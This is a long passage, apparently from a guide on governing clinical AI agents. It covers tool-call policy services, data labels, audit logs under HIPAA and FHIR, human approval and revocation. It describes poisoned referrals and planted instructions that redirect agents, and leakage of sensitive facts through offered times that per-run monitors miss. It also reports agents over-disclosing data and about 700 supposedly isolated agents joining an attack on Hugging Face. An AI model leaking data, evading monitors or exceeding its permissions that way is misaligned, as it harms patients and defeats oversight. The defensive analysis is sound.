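Giving both agents the original referral so that the second can check the first would undo much of the protection. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) notes that earlier safety studies of medical multi-agent systems placed the attack in one agent or in the agents' discussion, so the other agents still read clean input and could disagree. If every agent reads the same poisoned referral, they may all make the same mistake.

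A single agent also loses information between steps, as Bedi and colleagues' tests showed. If 15 steps each succeed 99 percent of the time, adding a handover as an equally reliable sixteenth step lowers the overall success rate only from 86.0 to 85.1 percent. Kearns's separated version was more accurate when there was no attack, at 86.5 percent compared with 72.5 percent.

The objection is convincing when agents hand over work in free prose, but much weaker when they use a form. Ordinary software can then compare the visit type with Dr. Haddad's order and stop the booking if they differ. With a single agent, the same confusion could occur inside the model, where software has nothing to compare.

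### Checking each call

Hospitals can't assume that their agent software includes a policy service, a separate program that approves or refuses each tool call before it runs. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three general toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are allowed, so an agent that may issue refunds could send one to an attacker's account.

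Mellafe Zuvic built a policy service called ScopeGate, which allows a call only if the tool is on its list of allowed tools, any restricted values such as account numbers have approval, the amount is below a ceiling, and the call has a one-time key that guards against repeats. In tests with simulated payments, it blocked all 48 disguised unauthorized calls and all 29 calls from an attacker that learned from each refusal, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. An earlier version had let through an amount that was not a number. The tests were small and used payment agents, not clinical ones.

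The approved values must come from people or from systems that the model can't influence. Otherwise an attacker who controls the model's output can also change those values.

In Dr. Haddad's clinic, a policy service could refuse a claim unless the schedule shows that she saw the patient that day, but it could not determine whether the visit justified code 99214. It also could not assume that credentials include every limit in a policy. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a policy lets an agent send one summary to one person, but a system translates that policy into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the permission correctly and still delivers to anyone. The hospital's policy service therefore has to check the document and the recipient itself.

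Combinations of calls are harder to judge than single ones. When *ToolGuardian* (2026) removed the rules that connect where data comes from with where it goes, its system still judged single calls correctly but let dangerous combinations through. The rules took negligible time to run, and the main effort was writing them and all the exceptions for legitimate work.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a calendar agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, although every step was allowed. Another model, Gemma-4, never did this. With a guard that checked each action against the stated purpose, the Qwen agent still disclosed too much in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every such case and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A hospital's policy service should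 likewise track what the agent has already sent about a patient, and to whom.

### Labels that follow the data

Labels attach the limit to the information itself. Mr. Pruitt's blood results could carry the label "treatment", and the tool that submits insurance forms would accept only data labelled "payment". A rule written by the billing and privacy staff would relabel his last scan report as "payment", because insurers need it. The notes on his depression would keep their original label, so the form would go out without them even if the model tried to include them.

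Zhou and Zhang describe two systems of this kind. CaMeL separates planning from data processing, tracks where each value came from, and checks the result at every tool call. Fides tracks whether data is confidential and whether its source is trustworthy, so an agent can take facts from a fax without letting the fax's text determine where a document goes. Kearns reports that CaMeL solved most tasks in a general benchmark with provable security, though its safeguards left some tasks unfinished. Researchers have rarely tested such defences in clinical software.

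Labels take a lot of work to get right. Monday's summary draws on the whole chart, so it inherits the strictest label in the chart, and the billing task can't use even the harmless sentences. Somebody has to write the rules for releasing information, and every system that handles the information has to preserve its labels. Labels also don't capture information that influences a decision without appearing in the result.

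### When every single run looks compliant

Pandey and colleagues explain why that last kind of failure is hard to catch. In their example, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It can leak the reason through the times it offers, without stating it.

Suppose an agent in Dr. Haddad's clinic has read Mr. Pruitt's whole chart and offers him a scan on Wednesday, June 9. It would have offered Monday if the chart had not mentioned depression. Both dates are free and suit the order. His psychiatric history has affected his care, even though the agent did not need it to schedule the scan.

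The rule the agent broke concerns two runs, t and t′, which must satisfy:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

"Low" covers the task and other ordinary inputs, and "hi" is the sensitive material the agent can read. D selects the part of that material that the purpose allows the agent to use. "Obs" is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the aspects of it that matter to the policy, such as which times the agent offered. If two runs differ only in information the agent shouldn't use, it must offer the same times in both.

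Any run satisfies this rule when compared with itself, so every run is compliant on its own. A monitor that examines one run at a time, however intelligent, can therefore catch a violation only if it also flags compliant runs. None of the six published defences that Pandey and colleagues surveyed, including CaMeL and Fides, compares separate runs.

Tests of nine language models as monitors supported this. Eight models approved every step of the prohibited pattern in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked at least one step in three trials. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight models recognised the violation every time, and Llama-4-Maverick recognised it in 17 of 30 trials.

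This shows that a monitor can miss the failure, but not that the failure is common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such leak in 80 scheduling trials, so its rate on those tasks is below about 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. The tasks were artificial, and no similar test has used patient charts.

A hospital could check for the problem by giving its agent two versions of a test chart, one with the depression notes and one without, and comparing the offers. It would have to repeat the test many times because a language model's choices vary by chance, and no number of runs could rule out a small effect.

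Pandey and colleagues also suggest preventing the problem by producing each disclosure only from information that its purpose allows. Using two agents does this only if the clinical agent doesn't choose the dates on the form after reading the whole chart. An ordinary program should copy the dates from Dr. Haddad's order instead. The office agent then won't know that Mr. Pruitt finds mornings difficult, even if the chart mentions it, unless he says so on the phone or Dr. Haddad adds it to the order.

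## How the audit trail shows who did what

In February 2027 Mr. Pruitt finds that his insurer's file on him mentions an antidepressant he stopped taking years ago. He asks the hospital how that information got there. The privacy officer has to work this out from the audit trail, the linked log entries that show who did what, for whom, when and under which permission.

For each entry, the officer has to decide whether Dr. Haddad acted, the agent acted for her, or the agent acted alone. If Dr. Haddad acted, the officer needs to talk to her. If the agent acted for her, the delegated scopes may be too broad. If the agent acted alone, the fault probably lies in its own permissions or in the task the hospital gave it.

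### Why a shared login leaves no answer

If the agent has been using Dr. Haddad's password, the EHR has logged its actions and hers under her name, and the officer has only circumstantial clues to tell them apart. Forty charts opened in one minute suggest software, but either she or the agent could have opened a single medication list just after six in the evening. Dr. Haddad may not remember whether she opened it, and the log would look the same whether she was right or wrong to blame the agent.

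Even a valid account name can mislead. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an AI note-taker joined an Ontario hospital's online liver rounds in September 2024 through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there. Nobody had hacked or forged anything, but a log that held only account names would have shown the departed physician attending the meeting.

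Brinsa also cites an Imprivata survey of 250 US health care leaders, 72 percent of whom reported that AI tools or agents were deployed without formal IT approval at least occasionally. Imprivata sells login software to hospitals, and "at least occasionally" includes rare cases, so the figure is poor evidence of how many agents use a clinician's account. Still, an IT department can't have given an agent its own identity if it doesn't know the agent exists.

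### What the Security Rule requires

HIPAA's Security Rule governs how organisations protect electronic health information. Four of its duties matter here, according to eCFR's *Part 164—Security and Privacy* and eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*:

- The organisation must assign a unique name or number for identifying and tracking each user.
- It must have hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems with electronic health information.
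- It must regularly review records of that activity, such as audit logs and access reports.
- It must verify that a person or entity seeking access is the one claimed.

Whether the first duty covers an agent depends on the word "user", which the rule defines as "a person or entity with authorized access". HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposes to delete "entity" because HIPAA's definition of "person" already includes entities. As with the workforce rules, that definition leaves out software. The rule also requires organisations to limit access to "persons or software programs" with access rights, so its drafters named software where they meant to include it. On a plain reading, then, the agent is not a user, and the first duty does not require the hospital to give it a unique identifier.

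An agent still cannot lawfully impersonate Dr. Haddad. HHS explains that a unique identifier lets an organisation track a user's activity and hold the user accountable for it, which is impossible if an agent shares Dr. Haddad's identifier. An agent that logs in as Dr. Haddad also fails the requirement that a person or entity seeking access be "the one claimed". The duty to record and examine activity applies whether the user is a person or software.

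The rule is vague about the logs themselves. The overhaul that HHS proposed in January 2025 would be far more specific:

| Question | Rule in force | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a unique identifier? | Each user | Each user and each technology asset, including software |
| What must the log contain? | The organisation decides, based on its risk analysis | All activity in the relevant systems, recorded in real time |
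| How often must someone review it? | "Regularly" | Software monitors continuously and alerts staff |
| How long must the organisation keep it? | No period stated for logs | The organisation's own policy decides |

The overhaul is not in force. HHS had planned a final rule for May 2026 but moved it to its list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027. Most new requirements would apply 180 days after the rule took effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects only some of the proposals to survive, probably the less controversial ones. The EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) reports more than 4,700 public comments, many of them about cost and deadlines. The association, which represents EHR developers, estimated that compliance would take a single developer more than 12,700 hours.

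HHS published a separate rewrite of the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027. The rewrite makes it easier to share records for care coordination but does not change the Security Rule. National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* still gives July 2027 as the forecast for the Security Rule overhaul.

A hospital has little reason to wait for this before identifying its agents. Much of the estimated cost comes from encryption, network changes and annual audits, while giving each agent its own client ID takes only a routine setting.

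### The fields that identify the agent

FHIR has two resources for recording who did what. An AuditEvent describes an event, such as a search of a chart or a refused request. A Provenance resource describes how a particular version of a record came to exist. In the widely used fourth release of FHIR, the main fields are:

| What the investigator needs | AuditEvent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| The party that acted | "agent" entry for the client | "agent.who" |
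| The party it acted for | "agent" entry for the user | "agent.onBehalfOf" |
| The purpose | "agent.purposeOfUse" | "reason" |
| The record | "entity.what" | "target" |
| The token's identifier | "agent.policy" | "policy", if the hospital chooses |

"Agent" in these field names means any participant, human or software.

AuditEvent leaves a lot of room for interpretation, so two systems can log the same event differently. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, a trial-stage guide, narrows the choices by specifying where each part of an OAuth token belongs in the entry, for both SMART launches and backend logins. The token's "sub" claim becomes the user, its "client_id" becomes the client, and its unique identifier, "jti", goes into "policy".

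IHE's mapping has no row for the "act" claim, which names the agent in a token obtained by exchange. If the agent requested the token itself, the audit entry still identifies it through "client_id". If a gateway requested the token, the entry may identify only the gateway, and the hospital has to add the agent to the entry.

The mapping also leaves out the token's scopes. The officer has to look up the "jti" in the authorization server's log to learn what the agent was allowed to do. If that server deletes its log after 90 days, she can still see that token tok-7f31 authorized the search, but she can no longer find out what else it permitted.

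The audit entry has a field for purpose of use, but IHE fills it from a token claim that SMART doesn't require. The hospital's software has to supply the purpose from the task the agent is performing. If it entered "treatment" by default every time, the entries would be correctly formatted, but the officer couldn't learn from the field why the agent acted.

### A delegated reading and a booking

The agent reads charts under the client ID chart-agent and makes appointments as booking-agent. With FHIR's codes shortened, this is the EHR's entry for Monday evening, when the agent searched Mr. Pruitt's prescriptions:

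```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "recorded": "2026-12-07T18:02:11-05:00",
  "subtype": "search",
  "outcome": "success",
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": "user",
      "who": "dr-haddad",
      "requestor": true,
      "policy": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:jti:tok-7f31",
      "purposeOfUse": "treatment"
    },
    { "type": "client", "who": "chart-agent" }
  ],
  "source": "hospital-fhir-server",
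  "entity": [
    { "what": "Patient/pruitt-4471" },
    { "query": "MedicationRequest?patient=pruitt-4471" },
    { "type": "X-Request-Id", "value": "visit-5530-02" }
  ]
}
```

IHE sets the "requestor" field to true for the user in every entry of this kind. If the agent had used a refresh token to run the search while Dr. Haddad slept, the entry would still mark her as the requestor. The field shows whose authority the request relied on, but it is not evidence that she asked for this particular search.

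On Tuesday afternoon the scheduling server logs the booking:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "recorded": "2026-12-08T14:12:40-05:00",
  "subtype": "create",
  "outcome": "success",
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": "user",
      "who": "booking-agent",
      "requestor": true,
      "policy": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:jti:tok-a904",
      "purposeOfUse": "patient administration"
    },
    { "type": "client", "who": "booking-agent" }
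  ],
  "source": "scheduling-server",
  "entity": [
    { "what": "Patient/pruitt-4471" },
    { "what": "Appointment/echo-6120" },
    { "type": "X-Request-Id", "value": "visit-5530-07" }
  ]
}
```

No clinician appears. When a program logs in for itself, the authorization server usually puts the program's own ID in "sub", so booking-agent is both user and client. The pair of names therefore answers the officer's question in every case but one:

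| What happened | User | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Haddad opened the chart | dr-haddad | ehr-desktop |
| The agent read it for her | dr-haddad | chart-agent |
| The agent acted alone | booking-agent | booking-agent |
| The agent used her password | dr-haddad | ehr-desktop |

The entries for Dr. Haddad's own work and for an agent with her password are identical.

Provenance is more useful to the next clinician than to the investigator. The Provenance for Monday's summary would list chart-agent as the author, Dr. Haddad as the person it acted for, and the scan reports and blood results as its sources. A colleague who opens the summary a year later can see that software wrote it and which records to check it against. For the appointment, Provenance would list booking-agent, with "onBehalfOf" empty, and Dr. Haddad's order as the source. Because Provenance describes records that somebody created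 or changed, it can't replace the AuditEvent when an agent only reads a record.

### Joining three logs

Suppose that the hospital keeps the EHR's log, an outside vendor runs the echocardiography laboratory's scheduling system and keeps its log, and the clearinghouse keeps a third. The officer gets extracts from all of them:

| Time | Log | Entry | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:02 | EHR | Prescriptions searched; dr-haddad through chart-agent; visit-5530-02 | The agent, for Dr. Haddad |
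| Tuesday 09:41 | EHR | Order echo-order-2208 created; dr-haddad through ehr-desktop | Dr. Haddad |
| Tuesday 14:12 | Scheduling | Appointment created; booking-agent; visit-5530-07 | The agent alone |
| Tuesday 19:26 | Clearinghouse | Prior authorization request received from the agent's account; visit-5530-11 | The agent alone |
| Tuesday 19:31 | Clearinghouse | Claim received from the agent's account; visit-5530-12 | The agent alone |

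The program around the language model created the number visit-5530 when it started preparing for the appointment, and it adds a suffix for each request. It sends the number to the EHR and the scheduling system in a web header called X-Request-Id. IHE recommends logging this header when a request includes it, so that an investigator can match the client's entry with the server's. Insurance messages don't have the header, but the prior authorization format has a trace number, and a claim has a patient control number that the sender chooses and the insurer returns with the payment. The program can put the visit number in both. Dr. Haddad placed her order herself, so it lacks the visit number, but the appointment refers to the order.

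The audit trail lets the officer tell Mr. Pruitt that the agent searched his prescriptions on Monday under Dr. Haddad's permission and sent the insurer a form on Tuesday under its own. Dr. Haddad did not send the form, and the hospital's copy includes the line about the antidepressant. Mr. Pruitt could not have learned this from the accounting of disclosures that HIPAA lets patients request, because that list omits disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations.

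Without the shared number, the officer has to match entries by patient and time. The scheduling vendor may use a different patient number from the EHR, and the clearinghouse identifies Mr. Pruitt by his insurance member number. The systems' clocks also differ. If two clocks may be up to two minutes apart in either direction and the agent submits 300 requests in ten minutes, the officer has to search a four-minute window containing about 120 requests. The member number would narrow these to Mr. Pruitt's, but if the agent retried after a lost reply, the officer still couldn't tell which entry belonged to which attempt. A wrong clock can also make events appear out of order, such as a claim before the visit.

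The number should be random or sequential and contain no medical record number or date of birth, because other companies receive it. It is also only as reliable as the program that assigns it. If the language model could choose the number, a planted instruction might cause the model to file one patient's request under another patient's visit.

### What the logs leave out

The three logs show the order of events, but they don't prove that the antidepressant got onto the form through Monday's search, because an old scan report might also mention it. To find out, the hospital would need a record of what was in the model's context when it wrote the form, which the servers the agent calls can't provide.

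A search entry also normally contains the search terms but not the results. The officer knows that the agent asked for all of Mr. Pruitt's prescriptions, but she has to infer which ones it received by looking at the EHR's current contents, and those contents may have changed since the search.

A missing entry doesn't prove that nobody viewed a record. PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access* reports that Epic found flaws in certain configurations of MyChart, its patient portal, that could let someone view records without leaving an entry in the audit trail. Epic found them by testing its software with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A hospital can check for such gaps by having a tester open marked records by every available route, then looking for each access in the log.

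The agent's reasons are harder to recover than its actions. South notes that a clerk's click on "submit" is a clear, auditable sign of what the clerk wanted. An agent may have acted on a spoken request, a forwarded email or a scanned form, and it had to interpret what the person meant. The log should therefore keep the original instruction or a reference to it, so that a reviewer can tell when the instruction was partly at fault, as it would be if Dr. Haddad had said "send them whatever they need".

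Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. If the officer finds the sentence "The insurer requires a full medication history" beside the form, she can check whether the insurer did require one. But the same model wrote that sentence, and it can produce a sensible explanation whether or not the explanation describes what led to the action. It may have filled in the box simply because the box was there. An explanation that the officer requests in February is even weaker evidence, because the model then has only the records she shows it and no memory of December.

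She can test the explanation by running the agent repeatedly with and without the insurer's request for a full history, like the paired runs for detecting hidden influence from a chart. If the agent includes the antidepressant equally often in both cases, the request probably didn't cause it. The test requires the same model version, instructions and documents, so the hospital has to record which versions it used. Even then, the test shows only how the agent tends to behave, and the original run may have been an exception.

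### Noticing improper access

An audit log helps only if someone reviews it. HHS describes an employee of a large medical center who improperly opened the records of more than 12,000 patients over seven months and sold some of the information to identity thieves. Investigators found signs that the center had not reviewed its logs regularly. In another case, a business associate did not notice an intruder for more than 18 months, until the intruder encrypted its files for ransom.

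HIPAA Journal reports two cases in which routine audits of access logs exposed employees who had spent more than a year looking at patients' records without a proper reason. Because both cases were detected, they can't show what share of improper access goes unnoticed, but the long delays suggest that many hospitals check too rarely.

The delay is far more harmful with an agent. The employee who opened 12,000 patients' records averaged about 57 a day. An agent that opens one chart a second would open that many in three hours and twenty minutes. The hospital could learn what had happened from a monthly review, but much too late to stop it, which is the best argument for HHS's proposal to monitor in real time.

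An agent's speed also makes the usual alarms go off too often. Monitoring software often compares a person's activity, such as how many charts they open or when they work, with their own habits or those of colleagues in the same job. An agent that prepares summaries for 100 clinicians with 18 patients each opens 1,800 charts a night. This would set off alarms for both volume and hour every night, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Even a check that wrongly flags only 1 percent of chart openings would raise 18 false alarms a night for the agent, compared with about one a week at most for a doctor who sees 18 patients a day.

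But an agent with its own identity can be easier to monitor than a doctor, because the hospital knows in advance which charts the agent should open. Dr. Haddad may have a good reason to look up a patient who isn't on her list, such as a colleague's question. Her agent has a list of 18 patients, and opening a nineteenth chart is suspicious however slowly the agent does it. The hospital can compare each access with the appointment list and stop the agent at the first mismatch. Patients added late to the clinic will cause some false alarms, so the check needs the current list, not that morning's.

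This check would not have caught the agent's search of Mr. Pruitt's prescriptions, because he was on the list. To detect when the agent reads too much of the right chart, the hospital can compare the types of record it opens with those the task needs. The baseline should be the agent's own behaviour in testing, since agents often fetch many irrelevant records. The hospital has to reset the baseline when the vendor changes the model, or a harmless change in how the agent searches will look like an attack.

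### How much to record

After a complaint like Mr. Pruitt's, the privacy officer would like a transcript of everything the model read and wrote. But that transcript is another copy of his chart, outside the EHR's access controls and perhaps on the vendor's servers. An engineer who isn't allowed to open his record could search the transcripts for his name and learn that he has depression.

A simple log of every request also stores many copies of the same pages, because language model programs typically resend the whole accumulated context to the model at every step. If 50 pages of a chart are in the context throughout a task with 27 tool calls (the average in PhysicianBench), the log stores 1,350 pages. Most are duplicates, but they are as sensitive as the originals.

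The log can avoid most of this copying by using references. FHIR servers can give each version of a record its own number, so the log can record that the agent read version 3 of a blood result without repeating the result. An investigator with permission can fetch that version from the EHR later, if the EHR keeps old versions. The hospital can also store its instructions to the model once and refer to them by number. But it has to save an exact copy of anything the agent sent outside, because running the task again may produce different text.

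IHE gives hospitals a similar choice for tokens. A minimal entry contains only identifiers, which have to be looked up in other systems, while a comprehensive one also includes details such as the clinician's name, organisation and NPI. The minimal form is enough for the EHR's own log, provided the authorization server keeps its records for as long. The comprehensive form is safer for a log kept by an outside company, because the hospital may have changed vendors by the time anyone checks the log. IHE advises against logging a whole token in either case. Anyone who read the log before the token expired could use the token.

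The Security Rule requires organisations to keep required documentation for six years (eCFR), but it does not clearly cover routine log entries. In its 2025 proposal, HHS asked whether it should set a retention period for them. Six years is sensible for the short structured entries, which are cheap to store and contain little clinical detail. Full transcripts are useful mainly while staff are testing a new agent or investigating a complaint, and a few weeks is usually long enough for someone to notice a problem and save the relevant ones. Under that schedule, Mr. Pruitt's transcript would have been gone when he complained after two months, but the officer could still have used the form, the log entries and the numbered records.

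## How an organisation approves, limits and shuts off an agent

Once the privacy officer learns that the agent sent an insurer a form disclosing a patient's old antidepressant prescription, someone has to stop the agent from sending more of these forms. This is much easier if the hospital has already decided who may stop the agent and which credentials that person must cancel.

### Inventory, owner and registration

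The hospital first needs a list of its agents. *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites the Imprivata survey of US health care leaders, which found agents in production at 28 percent of organisations and in pilots at another 44 percent.

To find AI that is already in use, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026) recommends looking for network traffic to known AI services, searching software inventories and reviewing past exceptions to IT policy. The Council is an industry coalition that advises the US government on protecting the health sector. The guide's methods could miss an agent that runs inside the EHR vendor's own data centre, so the hospital should also ask the vendor which agents are active and check every client ID on its authorization server.

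Each agent then needs a named human owner who understands its work and has the power to stop the agent. The head of scheduling could own booking-agent, and a senior cardiologist could own chart-agent. Delegating her permission to chart-agent doesn't make Dr. Haddad its owner, because she can't see what it does for her colleagues. If an owner leaves and nobody takes over, the hospital should suspend the agent.

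Tsipursky proposes an "authority map" for each agent, listing its owner, the systems and data it may use, and which actions need a person's approval. The Coalition for Secure AI would keep similar details in a registry, along with the agent's version, its credentials and whether it is active or revoked. One record can hold all of this. It should also list accounts outside the hospital, such as the agent's login at the clearinghouse, because someone will eventually have to close them.

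The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) recommends that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds have an existing committee approve the entry, and that those with more than 500 set up a dedicated one. In organisations of any size, clinicians with real authority must take part in decisions that affect care, and privacy or compliance staff in decisions about patient data. Decisions about booking must involve both groups, even though booking looks administrative.

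### Reviewing permissions and changes

Permissions tend to accumulate. A developer adds one to fix a problem, and nobody removes it when the problem goes away. Every few months, the owner should compare the permissions the agent holds with those it has used, and remove any unused ones that nobody can justify.

The review should examine agents as a group as well as individually. Tsipursky describes a 2026 incident during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A clinic is a very different setting, but its agents can also share a message queue or a folder, which a reviewer could miss by checking each agent's permissions separately.

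A new model or prompt can change what an agent does without changing its permissions. If somebody adds "complete every field" to the instructions for insurance forms, the agent may start filling in the "other history" box. The hospital should treat that edit like a software update and rerun its tests on past cases before the new version handles live ones.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council also warns that vendors' updates can reset security settings to their defaults. After each update, staff should check that the agent's limits still work by having it attempt a forbidden action on a test patient's record.

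The Coalition for Secure AI proposes tying a riskier agent's identity to a signed list of its code and model version. Software would check the running agent against the list and block high-impact actions if the two don't match. This works well when the model runs on the hospital's own computers. If the vendor calls another company's model over the internet, the hospital mostly has to trust the version name that company reports.

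### Which actions need a person

The table applies these ideas to Dr. Haddad's clinic. The numbers are illustrative starting points, not legal requirements.

| Action | Credential | A person's approval | Limit | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read chart | Dr. Haddad's delegated token | None for patients on her list | The next day's patients | Delete copies; nobody can reverse the disclosure |
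| Draft note | Dr. Haddad's delegated token | She reviews and signs it | One draft per visit | Discard it, or amend it after signing |
| Book | Agent's own | None if it matches the order | One appointment per order, 200 a day | Cancel and tell the patient |
| Cancel | Agent's own | None if the verified patient asks; otherwise the scheduling manager | 10 an hour | Restore the slot, if it is still free |
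| Request authorization | Agent's own | A clerk checks the form and attachments | Listed documents, one request per order | Withdraw it; the insurer keeps what it received |
| Submit claim | Agent's own | A coder approves the codes | One per completed visit, up to $500 | Void or replace it and refund any overpayment |
| Correct claim | Agent's own | A coder, unless the error is clerical | One correction per denial | Send another correction; the insurer keeps both |

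A person approves actions that are hard to reverse or that agents often get wrong in tests. Authorization requests need approval for both reasons. The agent can make routine bookings without approval, since they are neither hard to reverse nor often wrong, because the server checks each one against the order and the patient gets a confirmation.

The scheduling system could keep a cancelled slot empty for 15 minutes, which causes little disruption and gives staff time to notice a mistake before another patient can take it.

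Limits on the amount are less useful for claims than for ordinary payments. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of an agent that may pay approved suppliers' invoices of up to 5,000 and needs human approval above that. This works because a larger wrong payment does more harm. A $500 limit on office visits would catch a misplaced decimal point, but it would miss a visit coded as 99214 instead of 99213, which adds only about $40. The clinic should therefore also set an alert for a rise in the share of visits that the agent codes as 99214.

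No row lets the agent change a prescription or a clinical order. The Health Sector Coordinating Council likewise advises that AI should recommend such changes and leave people to make them.

If the software that enforces these limits fails, the agent should stop, even though patients will then wait longer on the phone. Otherwise an attacker could remove every limit by crashing one program.

### When approval becomes a reflex

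The hospital could ask for approval at every step, but people stop reading requests when they get too many. In the earlier example, the work for one patient took 15 steps, so 18 patients would mean 270 requests a day for Dr. Haddad. At ten seconds each, these would take her 45 minutes, and ten seconds is too short to check a chart summary.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns of "consent fatigue" and compares an agent that asks for approval too often with a thief who keeps sending login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "approve". The comparison is useful, but unlike a login prompt, which has almost nothing to read, a prior authorization form contains a page of details that can be wrong.

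Drug safety alerts are a closer comparison. They interrupt a doctor who is placing an order, and the quickest click usually lets the order continue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts in the studies it reviewed. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so the figures don't show how often clinicians missed a real danger.

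*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) provides better evidence that volume matters. Primary care clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell when more of the reminders were repeats.

In *The Digital Doctor* (2015), the physician Robert Wachter describes a teenager at a San Francisco hospital who received 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one because a doctor had entered the dose in the wrong unit. The doctor and a pharmacist each clicked past an alert, and a nurse gave him the tablets. He had a seizure but survived. All three had a chance to stop the error, but each had some reason to assume that somebody else had checked.

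A careless check prevents few mistakes. In the earlier 15-step example, a check that corrected 80 percent of errors raised the share of patients with no mistakes from 46 to 86 percent. A reviewer who corrects only 20 percent of errors would raise it to 54 percent.

One remedy is to approve a plan once. On Monday, Dr. Haddad could approve summaries for all 18 of Tuesday's patients, and the agent would ask again only if it needed something outside the plan, for example through a CIBA request to her phone. NIST mentions similar "flight plans" for agents as a way to reduce fatigue. Such plans work better for chart reading, where Dr. Haddad knows in advance what the agent needs, than for insurance forms, where the mistake is usually in the details.

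The approval screen should show the reviewer what to check, because a finished form with an approval button under it makes it easy to approve without reading. For an authorization request, the screen could place the insurer's question beside the agent's answer and the sentence in the chart that supports it.

The hospital can also test whether reviewers are paying attention. It could add 20 forms with known errors to a clerk's queue over a month, and block those forms from leaving the hospital. If the clerk approves half of them, the approval step is failing, and the hospital should probably send the clerk fewer forms.

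### Slowing an agent down or stopping it

An agent that has made three odd bookings may not need a full shutdown. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends first limiting the agent's rate, then restricting its inputs and outputs, then removing some of its abilities, and finally turning it off. For example, booking-agent could be limited to 20 bookings an hour, then blocked from using free text in messages, then blocked from cancelling appointments. The hospital needs a plan to keep care going at each step, which for a telephone agent means having clerks who can still answer the phones.

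These steps suit an agent's mistakes better than the theft of its credentials. A thief can use the credentials without the agent, so if the hospital suspects theft, it should skip the gentler steps and revoke the credentials at once. The same guide advises hospitals to treat AI agents as "a new category of insider" and compares an agent with EHR access and excessive permissions to a compromised employee. It recommends a unique identity for each agent, credentials guarded as carefully as an administrator's, and a record of the agent's normal behaviour. This advice is sound but takes up only part of a page in a guide of more than 100 pages.

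### What revocation reaches

If the hospital revokes chart-agent's refresh token, the agent can't get new access tokens, but its current one may still work. Many servers check only the token's signature and expiry date, which revocation doesn't change. A FHIR server that checks each token with the authorization server can refuse it immediately, but this adds a step.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage an agent can do after its access is revoked. An agent that renewed its token just before the revocation and opens one chart a second could open 570 more charts with Oracle's 570-second token, or 3,600 with a one-hour token.

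Tokens that the agent has obtained for other programs, such as lab-summariser, can remain valid after the original token stops working. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking a token also revoke every later delegation, either through a central service or by messaging each system to stop accepting the tokens. A hospital can arrange this for tokens that its own server issued. If lab-summariser got a token from another company's server, the hospital has to ask that company to revoke it.

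Disabling booking-agent in the EHR does not close its account at the clearinghouse, so the agent could still file a claim from information it already holds. The shutdown procedure should list each of the agent's accounts, who can close it and a telephone number that somebody answers at night.

Revoking a token also doesn't remove data the vendor already has. The vendor may hold Mr. Pruitt's summary in a cache, a backup or a transcript, and the hospital can separately demand that the vendor delete these copies.

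The theft of tokens from Salesloft in 2025 shows why a vendor's stored credentials are dangerous. Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chatbot that companies used on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of them had connected Drift to their customer records at Salesforce, so Drift held OAuth tokens for the connection. According to Salesloft's account of the investigation, attackers had access to its GitHub account, where it stored code, between March and June 2025. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens.

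Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce from August 8 to at least August 18, and searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers didn't need any customer's password because the tokens were genuine and Salesforce accepted them. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, which cut off the attackers but also disconnected legitimate customers.

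The case did not involve a clinical agent, but a company that runs chart agents for 300 hospitals could hold the same kind of credential for each of them. A hospital can reduce the risk by accepting the vendor's requests only from known network addresses, and by using tokens that work only with a matching private key. The key requirement helps if a token leaks through a log, but much less if the attacker controls the vendor's servers, where the keys may also be stored. Narrow scopes limit what the attacker can read in both situations.

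### When the clinician leaves

If Dr. Haddad resigns, or the hospital suspends her privileges (its permission for her to treat patients there), her delegation to the agent should end when her own access does. HIPAA's Security Rule calls for procedures to end a staff member's access when the job ends. The hospital should connect those procedures to the authorization server, so that closing her account also cancels every refresh token issued under it.

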